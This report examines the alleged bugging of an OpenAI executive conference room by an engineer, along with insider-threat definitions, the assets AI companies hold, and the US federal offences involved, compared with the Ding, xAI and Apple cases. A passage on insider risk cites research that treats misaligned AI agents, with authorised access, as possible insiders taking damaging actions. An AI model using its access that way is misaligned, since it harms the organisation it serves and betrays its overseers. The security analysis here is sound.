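# The alleged bugging of OpenAI and the insider threat to AI companies

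## Insider threats and what an AI company keeps secret

In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In a criminal complaint, the government accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. It charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications (U.S. Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). No court has found him guilty, and a judge released him on a $1 million bond that prosecutors then asked the court to revoke, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider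 threat problem*, 2026).

### Who counts as an insider

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, permission to use an organisation's resources, or who has inside knowledge of them. Those resources include staff, buildings, information, equipment and networks. An engineer who has resigned is therefore still an insider. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use their access, or their understanding of the organisation, to harm it, whether deliberately or not.

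The web page *Insider Threat Mitigation* quotes a narrower definition from the National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, which covers any person "with authorized access" but does not mention people who used to have it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), by Paul Martin, a specialist in protective security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute, uses a harsher definition, "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Under that definition, Alfozan is an insider only if the allegations are true. Under CISA's, every employee is an insider once hired, and OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025, according to the complaint. CISA's definition is more useful here because it allows a discussion of what employees could do without judging what any of them did.

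Some insiders cause harm deliberately, for personal gain or because of a grievance such as a missed promotion or a dismissal. CISA's examples include leaking documents, sabotaging equipment and taking intellectual property "in the false hope of advancing their careers".

Carelessness is a more ordinary threat. CISA distinguishes people who know the rules and ignore them, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, from people who make mistakes, such as accidentally emailing a confidential document to a competitor because they mistyped the address. Neither group means any harm, but both can help a spy. In January 2026 MeriTalk quoted a CISA warning that human error can create weaknesses "that adversaries can exploit".

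Some insiders act for somebody else. CISA calls this collusion, and mainly means criminals who recruit an employee to help with fraud, theft or espionage. Martin and Mercer place insiders on a scale, from those who direct themselves to those whom an outside party manipulates, directs or coerces. They see the greatest potential for harm in insiders whom a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. They also report that most known insiders turned after they joined, rather than taking the job with hostile plans already in mind.

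An insider may volunteer rather than be recruited. *Insider Threat*, training material from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites a report on known American spies, 70% of whom had volunteered. The figure excludes spies who were never caught, and it concerns national-security secrets, so it applies only loosely to a software company. Still, it suggests that a company that watches only for approaches from foreign agents will miss employees who make the first approach.

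An outsider who logs in with a stolen password is harder to classify. CISA's list has no entry for him, and he isn't an insider by its definition, since nobody gave him access. Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, includes him anyway, in comments that Security Magazine carried in September 2026. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* quotes Booth as saying that when someone uses valid credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether malice, a mistake or a hijacked account is behind an action. Booth is right that these cases look alike to a security team, which sees only the account's activity, but they need different remedies. A second login check, on a phone or a hardware key, stops many password thieves but does nothing about an employee who is using her own account.

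The OpenAI case is an awkward fit for the official definition of an insider threat as the misuse of *authorised* access. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive conference room or take part in meetings there, so an unauthorised entry would seem closer to burglary. But CISA applies the term "insider" to the person, and one of its examples is anyone whose badge marks them as having regular or continuous access, including contractors, custodians and repair staff as well as employees. Even if badge holders have no permission to enter a particular room, they can use their authorised access to get through the front door and into corridors where a burglar would stand out.

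CISA's fact sheet *Insider Threats 101* (2024) also lists "special understanding" of an organisation among the things an insider can misuse, and knowing which room the executives meet in is that kind of understanding. Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them. An employee who enters a room he isn't authorised to enter is therefore still an insider, because he has a badge.

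A cleaner presents the opposite problem, because she may enter the room every evening but has no permission to know what people discuss in it. Permission to enter a place is separate from permission to have the information there. The need-to-know rule covers information, and limits people to what their present task requires.

Some writers now apply the term to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own with access to an organisation's files and accounts. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and damaging actions, and argue that AI models inside government agencies now have both the access and the capacity for such actions. They point out that most official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover the models. Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity"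 in their own definition. Booth also counts AI agents, which, SecureWorld notes, goes further than CISA's guide does explicitly. CISA revised that guide in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, its new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, which makes AI an instrument of the threat. It is hard to dispute that the models have access, but the claim that they could act harmfully rests mostly on experiments in artificial settings. Pistillo and colleagues accept that these experiments do not settle how a model will behave in real use, though they cite occasional anomalies there as well.

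### What there is to steal

*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. A thief with enough suitable chips can run the model without having paid to train it, and can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company that built the model can't see who is using the stolen copy or cut off their access. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, and they don't include instructions for building the next model.

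Weights are also bulky. Take a model with a trillion of these numbers, at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Weights leak when a person with wide permissions copies the files, or when an intruder takes over that person's account. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than eighteen days if the company caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second. The size of the files therefore gives defenders time to notice a copy made over a network. It will not stop somebody who can plug a portable drive into the right machine, because such a drive can hold two terabytes.

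*Source code*, the programs a company uses to train, test and run its models, is far smaller, and many more people need it for their daily work. A rival who obtains it saves engineering time and can learn how the company does things. A hacker can search it for flaws. It leaks in the same form in which employees legitimately use it, as a copy on a laptop.

The way a company stores its code affects how many people can reach it. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to five people familiar with its practices cited by Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was so dense and confusing that it may have deterred some thieves, but that protection has weakened because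 AI agents can sift through that much material.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain the model weights or the critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, since the whole engineering staff could have access to "most of the code" but not to the most valuable part. The five sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in appearing secure, so it remains uncertain how much is restricted.

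*Technical secrets* are the methods, results and designs that help a rival build a similar model without having the original's weights. They include failures, since a laboratory that knows an expensive experiment failed can skip it. These secrets are most useful to a competitor that already has chips and good engineers and only needs to know which approaches to pursue.

Some of these secrets are short enough to fit in a sentence. An invented example is "Train on the easy problems first and you need half the chips", which has 60 characters and is about thirty billion times smaller than the two-terabyte file. Such a sentence is seldom enough alone, because a rival's engineers still have to work out the settings and fix what breaks. But they would know where to look, and finding that out can be the expensive part.

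Technical secrets leak through documents, chat and people who change jobs. The five people told Reuters that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of them and OpenAI itself said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Such restrictions don't stop employees from disclosing what they have already read and remember.

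*Strategic information* means non-public plans, deals, priorities and government contacts. A competitor who knows a launch date can launch a week earlier. The other side in a negotiation can learn how far the company will go, and a foreign government can find out what another government has asked for. Much of this information quickly goes out of date, so a thief needs continuing access more than a single theft. It leaks from calendars, travel plans, slides and email, and an internal search tool can gather the pieces. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

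*Customer data* differs from all of these because a leak first harms people outside the company. Users type medical worries, legal troubles and unpublished work into chatbots, and businesses upload contracts and code. A thief could use these records for blackmail or fraud, a government could use them to identify its critics, and a competitor could read a customer's trade secrets. The records leak when someone with database access looks up a person without a legitimate reason, when a contractor's account has too much access, or when an employee sends an export to the wrong address.

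### Why speech is hard to protect

A company can restrict which accounts have access to the files on a server and record which files each account opens or copies. If it keeps those records, investigators can consult them months later. But anyone within earshot of a conversation can hear all of it, and the company has no log to search afterwards and no access to revoke. Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key, but it can't protect a conversation in a room, because the people there have to hear plain words.

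Someone who listens and remembers leaves no physical evidence, but a recorder left in a room can be found. According to the complaint, OpenAI's staff found the device on or about September 30, roughly two days after it was installed, and the company checked security camera footage to see who had been near the room. Such footage cannot establish what the microphone picked up, and the device's contents were encrypted.

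Meetings also combine information that computer systems keep separate. A company can put a research result in one compartment (a set of information, systems or rooms open only to a named group) and a draft contract in another, so that no single account reaches both. But the executives who decide what to build and whom to sell it to have to discuss the two together. According to the complaint, meetings in the OpenAI conference room frequently covered proprietary research, product plans, business opportunities and dealings with governments. A microphone in the room could pick up all of these discussions, whereas a thief on the network would need access to several compartments to collect as much.

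## The recording device found at OpenAI and the case against an engineer

Nearly everything public about the case comes from prosecutors. They opened it with a US federal criminal complaint, which is a sworn statement of allegations. A complaint only has to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, and the accused cannot respond before a judge accepts it. Prosecutors added allegations in October, when they asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail, and in November, when they asked it to send him back. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

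### From the hiring to the arrest

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national. His lawyers told the court that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and held permanent residence since 2020, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) cites his LinkedIn profile, which lists an earlier job at Meta. OpenAI hired him in July 2025, and he worked there as an engineer on the product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

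The events in the complaint took place about fourteen months later. On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it on or about September 28. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera at that time, so prosecutors have to show by other means who put the recorder there.

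Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed Alfozan six times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. This alone is weak evidence. An engineer may pass a room that often on the way to the kitchen, and the number means little without a count of how often his colleagues passed it. The evidence would be stronger if he was near the room when the device was installed.

According to the complaint, he also used a workplace productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Someone planning to record executives would want to know where and when they meet, but people who organise meetings ask the same things. The alleged search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, is harder to explain as routine office work. But prosecutors also say that a Saudi venture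 was trying to hire him, and someone considering such an offer might look up his employer's dealings with the country for his own reasons.

After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On October 5 it filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television, according to the FBI. This is stronger evidence than the September footage because it concerns the spot where staff had found the recorder. It is weaker if many employees had heard about the find by then, since a curious colleague might have looked there too.

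Accounts of that footage differ. A KQED photo caption and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) both describe Alfozan "planting" a hidden recorder on October 5. "Planting" is probably a mistake, because staff had found the recorder five days earlier and the complaint dates its installation to about September 28. Those dates fit a man checking behind the television.

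According to the complaint, Alfozan left a bag unattended in a different room of the building before his arrest. It contained his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. If that is right, the bag links him directly to a recording device, which the footage and the workplace searches do not, but it does not prove that he had used the second recorder or installed the first. Newsday reported that OpenAI also said it had evidence that he planned to place other listening devices in the office.

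Investigators also accuse him of using his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build an audio recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. That research would connect him to making a device as well as to the room. But because the account was his wife's, prosecutors would have to show that he did the research.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on October 9. The court unsealed the complaint on October 13, the day he first appeared in court. The single charge, intercepting oral communications, carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

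Senior officials' statements about the arrest went well beyond the charge. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, FBI Director Kash Patel said that the recorder was there to capture talk about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of guarding American intellectual property "from foreign threats". As Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) pointed out, the complaint does not allege spying. It also gives no details of what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

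### OpenAI's account

The complaint did not name the company, but OpenAI confirmed the same day that the recorder had been in one of its offices. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated" and said it had reported it to the FBI and fired the employee. The company said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or removed "model weights, source code, or customer data".

That assurance does not cover technical secrets or strategic information, which are what executives mostly discuss in meetings. Someone could record a boardroom without opening any file of model weights. OpenAI also qualified the access with the word "inappropriately", which matters because an engineer normally has permission to open a lot of source code. OpenAI issued the statement thirteen days after the device was found, while the FBI was still investigating.

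The statement is most informative about the weights, because files that large are hard to copy over a network unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about source code, because an unauthorized copy on an engineer's laptop looks much like an authorized one.

OpenAI said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. It did not say in the statement which models it used, what material it gave them or how much of the work human investigators did.

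Those details would change what the claim means. If staff showed a model photographs of the recorder and asked what kind of hardware it was, the model performed a modest technical task. Picking one employee out of a whole company from camera footage, door records and search logs would be far more impressive, and far more intrusive. The recorder's encrypted contents would presumably have been little help in either case. It is also unclear whether the investigators already suspected Alfozan when they turned to the models, or whether the models' output first implicated someone else.

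The same uncertainty affects the installation date, September 28, for which the complaint relies on OpenAI. The room had no camera that day. The company may have inferred the date from corridor footage, the device itself or a model's analysis of several records. If a model's output helped to establish the date or the name, the defence has good reason to ask how reliable that output was. OpenAI sells these models and benefits if people believe they can catch a spy, so its description needs more support than one sentence from a spokesperson.

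### The detention memo and the refusal of bail

A US court may hold a defendant before trial if no release conditions would reasonably assure that he will appear in court. The bail argument was therefore mainly about whether Alfozan would flee, and much less about whether he had planted a recorder.

In a memo filed on October 18, prosecutors wrote that he had been "mere days" away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia. He had booked one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their baby son from San Francisco to Riyadh via Istanbul on October 12. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so by about mid-September. They said the couple planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave in Saudi Arabia.

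The date of purchase is good evidence against the suggestion that he planted a recorder and then arranged his escape. It is weaker evidence against the theory that he already knew he was leaving and wanted to collect what he could first. Paternity leave is a natural reason for the trip, and if he had applied for it, his lawyers could presumably show this with OpenAI's records.

His wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. According to prosecutors, the Saudi government first paid for their one-way tickets, and when that flight fell through, a Saudi military official booked them on another. 凤凰网 reports that they flew business class to Qatar on the second flight, while CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* gives their destination as Saudi Arabia. Qatar may have been a stopover.

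The defence said the military official was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and intended to return to support her husband. A family tie would make the second booking look much less suspicious, but it would not explain why the Saudi government had paid for the first.

The visa explanation could be true even though the defence also told the court that she holds a visitor visa valid until 2033. A US visitor visa only lets its holder travel to the border and ask to enter. Officials set the length of each stay separately, so her permitted time could have run out while her visa was still valid.

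Prosecutors also described "frequent communication" between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. The messages bear on the risk of flight because they suggest that he had work waiting for him abroad, and his dismissal removed the reason he had given for staying at OpenAI. They are not in themselves signs of espionage, since recruiters pursue AI engineers all the time.

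Prosecutors pointed to Alfozan's decade of high pay in the technology industry and at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia. William Pernik, one of his lawyers, said Alfozan would put up nearly everything he owned, about $1 million in a US investment account. Pernik added that Alfozan, who had a US citizenship interview in November, was "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream". The citizenship application is a real tie to the country, though the pending criminal charge is likely to delay any decision on it.

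Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, heard the arguments on October 19. He found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, and refused to release him to home confinement.

Much of the difficulty came from a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's entire bond. Tse asked whether that would hold "Even if I set it at $10 million?" and said it looked like a "blank check". A bond discourages a defendant from fleeing because he, or someone he cares about, would lose the money. If a foreign government will pay any amount, raising the bond adds no pressure. The letter also weakened Alfozan's offer of his own savings, because Tse wondered whether Saudi Arabia would reimburse him if he fled and forfeited them.

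### November and the $1 million bond

On November 6 Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the single charge. On November 17, after the defence asked for a speedy trial, trial judge Vince Chhabria set a date of January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Chhabria also said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until November 24 to hand over FBI reports. The article does not mention an indictment, the formal grand jury charge that a federal felony trial normally requires unless the defendant waives it.

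The two sides also disagree about whether Alfozan's lawyers may use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to review the evidence. Prosecutors object, probably in part because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. If the files include recordings of OpenAI's executives, the defence would be putting them into a rival's product, although a court could set conditions on how that product stores them. The defence has about two months to prepare, and an AI model can get through recordings and reports much faster than a few lawyers can.

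Tse took up bail again on November 24 and this time ordered Alfozan's release. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan had to pay $500,000 of the $1 million bond, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and may not leave Northern California.

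Tse was describing what prosecutors had shown him so far, and did not rule that Alfozan was not a spy. People flee ordinary charges too, so a lack of evidence of spying doesn't obviously settle whether a defendant will run. It probably matters because Saudi Arabia would have a strong reason to help an agent flee if he could testify about the government, and a much weaker one to help a citizen escape trial for bugging his employer. Without evidence that Alfozan was an agent, the tickets and the consulate's letter look more like help for a family in trouble.

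The way the bond divides the money may also partly address Tse's concern in October. If Alfozan flees, his friends become liable for up to $500,000. Saudi Arabia could reimburse them too, but he would be risking the savings of people he has known for years.

On November 25, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that he had as little reason to stay as when Tse first detained him. They were right that the facts behind the October ruling still held. He still had contacts in the Saudi government, and his wife and son had left. His lawyer answered that he had obeyed all the conditions of his release and was not a flight risk. The motion was due for a hearing on the afternoon of December 3. He had been free for only about a week by then, so his good conduct was still weak evidence of how he would behave as the trial approached.

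### What was recorded, for whom and why

The November motion also contains the government's most detailed allegations about the recordings. Investigators said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, running through September 2026. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many contained discussions that "may contain trade secrets". Investigators also said they had found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" he recorded many meetings that he did not attend and had no authority to attend.

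It is unclear how these recordings relate to the device behind the television. Staff found that device about two days after it was allegedly installed, and its contents were encrypted. Someone could make dozens of recordings in two busy days, but a series that ran through September suggests either an earlier installation or another device. If any of the recordings date from before the middle of the month, the defence's point about the plane tickets is also weaker, because the recording would have begun before he bought them.

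An earlier start would also make OpenAI's security look worse. Finding a recorder after two days is a respectable result, but if executives' meetings had already been leaking for weeks, the company had missed earlier recorders. Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job", according to AsiaOne, while former employees who had complained about security for years said that the find did not surprise them.

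The contents of the recordings remain private. The phrase "may contain trade secrets" could cover anything from a training method that was very expensive to discover to an argument about a launch date. OpenAI has an interest in keeping the details out of open court, even if they would help to secure a conviction, because a public trial could reveal the secrets it wants to protect.

It is just as unclear who the recordings were meant for. Besides the royal, Alfozan had contacts among representatives of the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, according to court records that Focal News cites. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he allegedly replied "100", slang for full agreement. The exchange is evidence of sympathy, and perhaps of interest in a job, but not that he passed anything on. The allegations reported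 so far do not include his sending a recording or a transcript to anyone.

Prosecutors have not settled on a motive either. In the October memo, they wrote that he might have wanted to improve "his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both, and they warned that the investigation could bring "additional serious charges". Most of the known evidence fits either motive. Notes from OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials would be as useful to a ministry negotiating with the company as to an engineer who hoped to join a Saudi start-up already knowing his old employer's plans for the country.

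## Eavesdropping, trade-secret theft and espionage compared

The eavesdropping charge against Alfozan does not depend on whether he wanted a better job or meant to help a foreign government. His motive would matter a great deal if prosecutors added charges of trade-secret theft. The maximum prison term for stealing trade secrets to benefit a new employer is twice that for illegal eavesdropping, and the maximum for stealing them to benefit a foreign government is three times as long.

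### Four federal offences

Four federal offences in the US Code bear on the case. They appear under the headings *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), *Theft of trade secrets*, *Economic espionage* and *Agents of foreign governments*.

| Offence | Prosecutors must prove that the accused | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of oral communications (section 2511) | intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to capture private speech, with a link to interstate commerce such as business premises | 5 years |
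| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, or tried to; meant someone other than its owner to benefit economically; and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, or tried to, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |
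| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (section 951) | acted in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |

Economic espionage also carries a fine of up to $5 million, against $250,000 for each of the others.

Eavesdropping is the easiest of the four to prove. Prosecutors don't have to show that the speakers said anything valuable or that the eavesdropper played the recording. Trying to use a device is enough, which helps prosecutors here because the conference-room recorder's contents were encrypted. They do have to prove intent, but the U.S. Department of Justice says the recorder was hidden in toilet paper, which makes it very unlikely that someone left it there by accident.

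Federal law generally lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant consents. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan recorded meetings he did not attend, which would take those recordings outside this exception. The exception also does not apply to recordings made to commit a crime or a civil wrong, so an engineer who recorded his own team's meetings to steal trade secrets would not be protected by having attended them.

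Knowingly using or passing on the contents of an illegal recording is a separate offence, also punishable by up to five years in prison. If investigators found that Alfozan had sent someone a recording, prosecutors could charge him with that offence whatever the meeting was about.

Theft of trade secrets requires much more proof. The information must be valuable because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The company's own security is therefore evidence at trial. If thousands of employees could open a document they didn't need for their work, the defence can argue that the company never treated it as a secret. Prosecutors must also show that the accused intended someone other than the owner to profit, which could be hard if an engineer took files home only to look back at his old work.

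Congress widened this offence in December 2012 after an appeals court freed Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs. The court held that the law did not cover such internal code, and the amendment closed that gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2013). The law now covers secrets related to any product or service that a company uses, or intends to use, in interstate commerce. AI companies benefit from the change because they seldom sell the code that trains their models.

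To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the accused intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that he would. They don't have to prove injury to the owner or economic benefit, and the foreign government need not have asked for the secret or received it. But there must still be a trade secret, and much of the strategic information that executives discuss may not qualify. For example, a foreign ministry might badly want to know what another country's officials said to OpenAI over lunch, but their remarks probably wouldn't count as OpenAI's trade secret.

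Section 951 covers people who agree to act under a foreign government's direction or control, whether or not a secret is involved. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco used it against Ahmad Abouammo, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmed Almutairi in a US Department of Justice *Criminal Complaint* covering 2014 to 2018. Abouammo and Alzabarah had worked at Twitter, and prosecutors accused them of looking up users' private data for Saudi Arabia. Such data would not fit a trade-secret charge well, because the harm falls mainly on the users.

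The Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors may often be able to charge the same person with both economic espionage and the foreign-agent offence. But an engineer who steals a design on his own initiative, hoping to sell it to a foreign government ministry, could be guilty of economic espionage without being anyone's agent.

### One charge and several speeches

The October complaint charges interception but none of the other three offenses. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney whose office brought the case, nevertheless said the arrest reflected efforts to prosecute "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint". A person who bugs an executive conference room may well be trying to steal technology, but that is an inference about his purpose, and the complaint did not charge him with theft. The "foreign threats" that Jay Clayton mentioned would also require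 proof that Alfozan meant to benefit a foreign government or was working under its direction.

The officials may still be right even though the charge falls short of what they said in their speeches. Prosecutors who think a suspect is about to leave the country charge what they can already support, and they can add charges later. For example, they first indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage counts eleven months later.

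Something similar could happen to Alfozan. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that in late October investigators were examining whether he had planned to share company information with Saudi officials, which could lead to an economic espionage charge. It reported no completed transfer. On November 18, Constantin wrote that Alfozan had still not been charged with espionage.

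The narrow charge may also suit OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping its secrets out of open court. In a trade-secret trial, prosecutors have to identify the secrets and persuade a jury that they were valuable. To prove eavesdropping, they have much less need to explain what the executives were talking about. Federal law requires judges in trade-secret and economic espionage prosecutions to make whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to keep the secrets confidential, and the government can appeal immediately if a judge orders it to disclose one. That rule doesn't cover eavesdropping cases, although judges can issue protective orders in those too.

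### Linwei Ding and the missing foreign government

Ding's case shows that a foreign purpose is much harder to prove than a theft. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of Google's confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that link its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He took no model weights, but a rival could use the documents to build the kind of machine that companies train models on.

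Meanwhile he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then founded his own. He told investors he could copy Google's designs and adapt them into an AI supercomputer. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Google detected unusual activity on its systems and alerted the authorities, according to Hoodline (2025), but it did so late. Ding was still working there nineteen months after the first uploads.

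At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers contested two elements of the offences. They first argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that Google's workplace rules were being turned into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," Lora Krsulich told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing, the defence turned to intent. Another of his lawyers, Grant Fondo, said that Ding had apparently "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

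The jury rejected both arguments and convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Missakian promised to protect American intellectual capital "from foreign interests". But on August 20 the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

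A judge can overturn a guilty verdict in this way only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, so the ruling was a severe criticism of the government's case. Still, it is easy to see why jurors believed Ding wanted to help China. He had applied to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help bring China's computing power to an international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two entities that the Chinese government controlled.

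The judge evidently gave less weight to those ambitions. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A founder may tell a government what it wants to hear mainly to get its money. If Ding did so, his application is better evidence that he wanted to succeed in business than that he intended to hand Google's designs to the state.

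The judge was Vince Chhabria, who will also preside over Alfozan's trial. His earlier ruling does not bind him on different facts, but prosecutors now know that he won't treat foreign contacts and praise for a country as sufficient proof. They would probably need to support the Saudi contacts they describe with evidence of a plan, such as a message offering recordings to an official. The Saudi venture that was recruiting Alfozan could also count as a foreign instrumentality if the Saudi government owns or controls it. Prosecutors could then try to show that he meant to benefit the venture.

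Ding's remaining convictions carried up to ten years each. *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026) reported that he received 11 months and 29 days. Lawyers for non-citizens often seek a sentence just short of a year because US immigration law attaches harsher consequences to longer sentences for theft, though the judge may have had other reasons for Ding's sentence. In theory, Alfozan could spend far longer in prison for eavesdropping than Ding will for stealing the designs of a supercomputer, but the statutory maximum is a poor guide to what a defendant will serve.

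Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Officials can impose sanctions without a jury verdict, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage counts.

### Employees who move to a rival

A 2016 law also lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court, and an owner who wins may obtain double damages, court orders and lawyers' fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Nobody goes to prison in such a case, and the owner only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

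xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes the complaint. Li had helped to develop Grok, xAI's model. He allegedly sold about $7 million of company stock in July, copied trade secrets to his own devices on the day of the last sale, and resigned three days later with an offer from OpenAI. xAI said that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars, a figure that it had every reason to put high.

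xAI's security logs had recorded the copying, but nobody acted on them until a routine review on August 11, seventeen days after the copying and two weeks after Li had resigned. By then the company could only ask for its files back. It says that Li confessed in a handwritten note, with his criminal lawyer present, but that he had changed the password to an account containing some of the files. When the suit was reported, Li had not publicly given his account, and no court had tested xAI's claims. The complaint did not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that Li ever started work there.

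In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two of its employees who used to work at Apple. The dispute concerns hardware rather than AI models, since OpenAI is developing its own device. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the allegations. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, allegedly kept an Apple laptop when he left, got back into the company's network through an unknown flaw in its login system, and downloaded dozens of confidential files, including engineering presentations and specifications for unreleased products. He also allegedly got a steady flow of information from a colleague still at Apple and coached her for an interview at OpenAI.

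The other employee, Tang Yew Tan, had overseen product design for the iPhone. Apple says that at OpenAI he questioned Apple staff during job interviews, used Apple's internal code names to get them to talk, and asked them to bring designs and prototypes. If this is true, the interviews show that an employee can give away secrets without copying a file. A candidate who wants the job has a reason to answer, and Apple's computers have no record of what they say.

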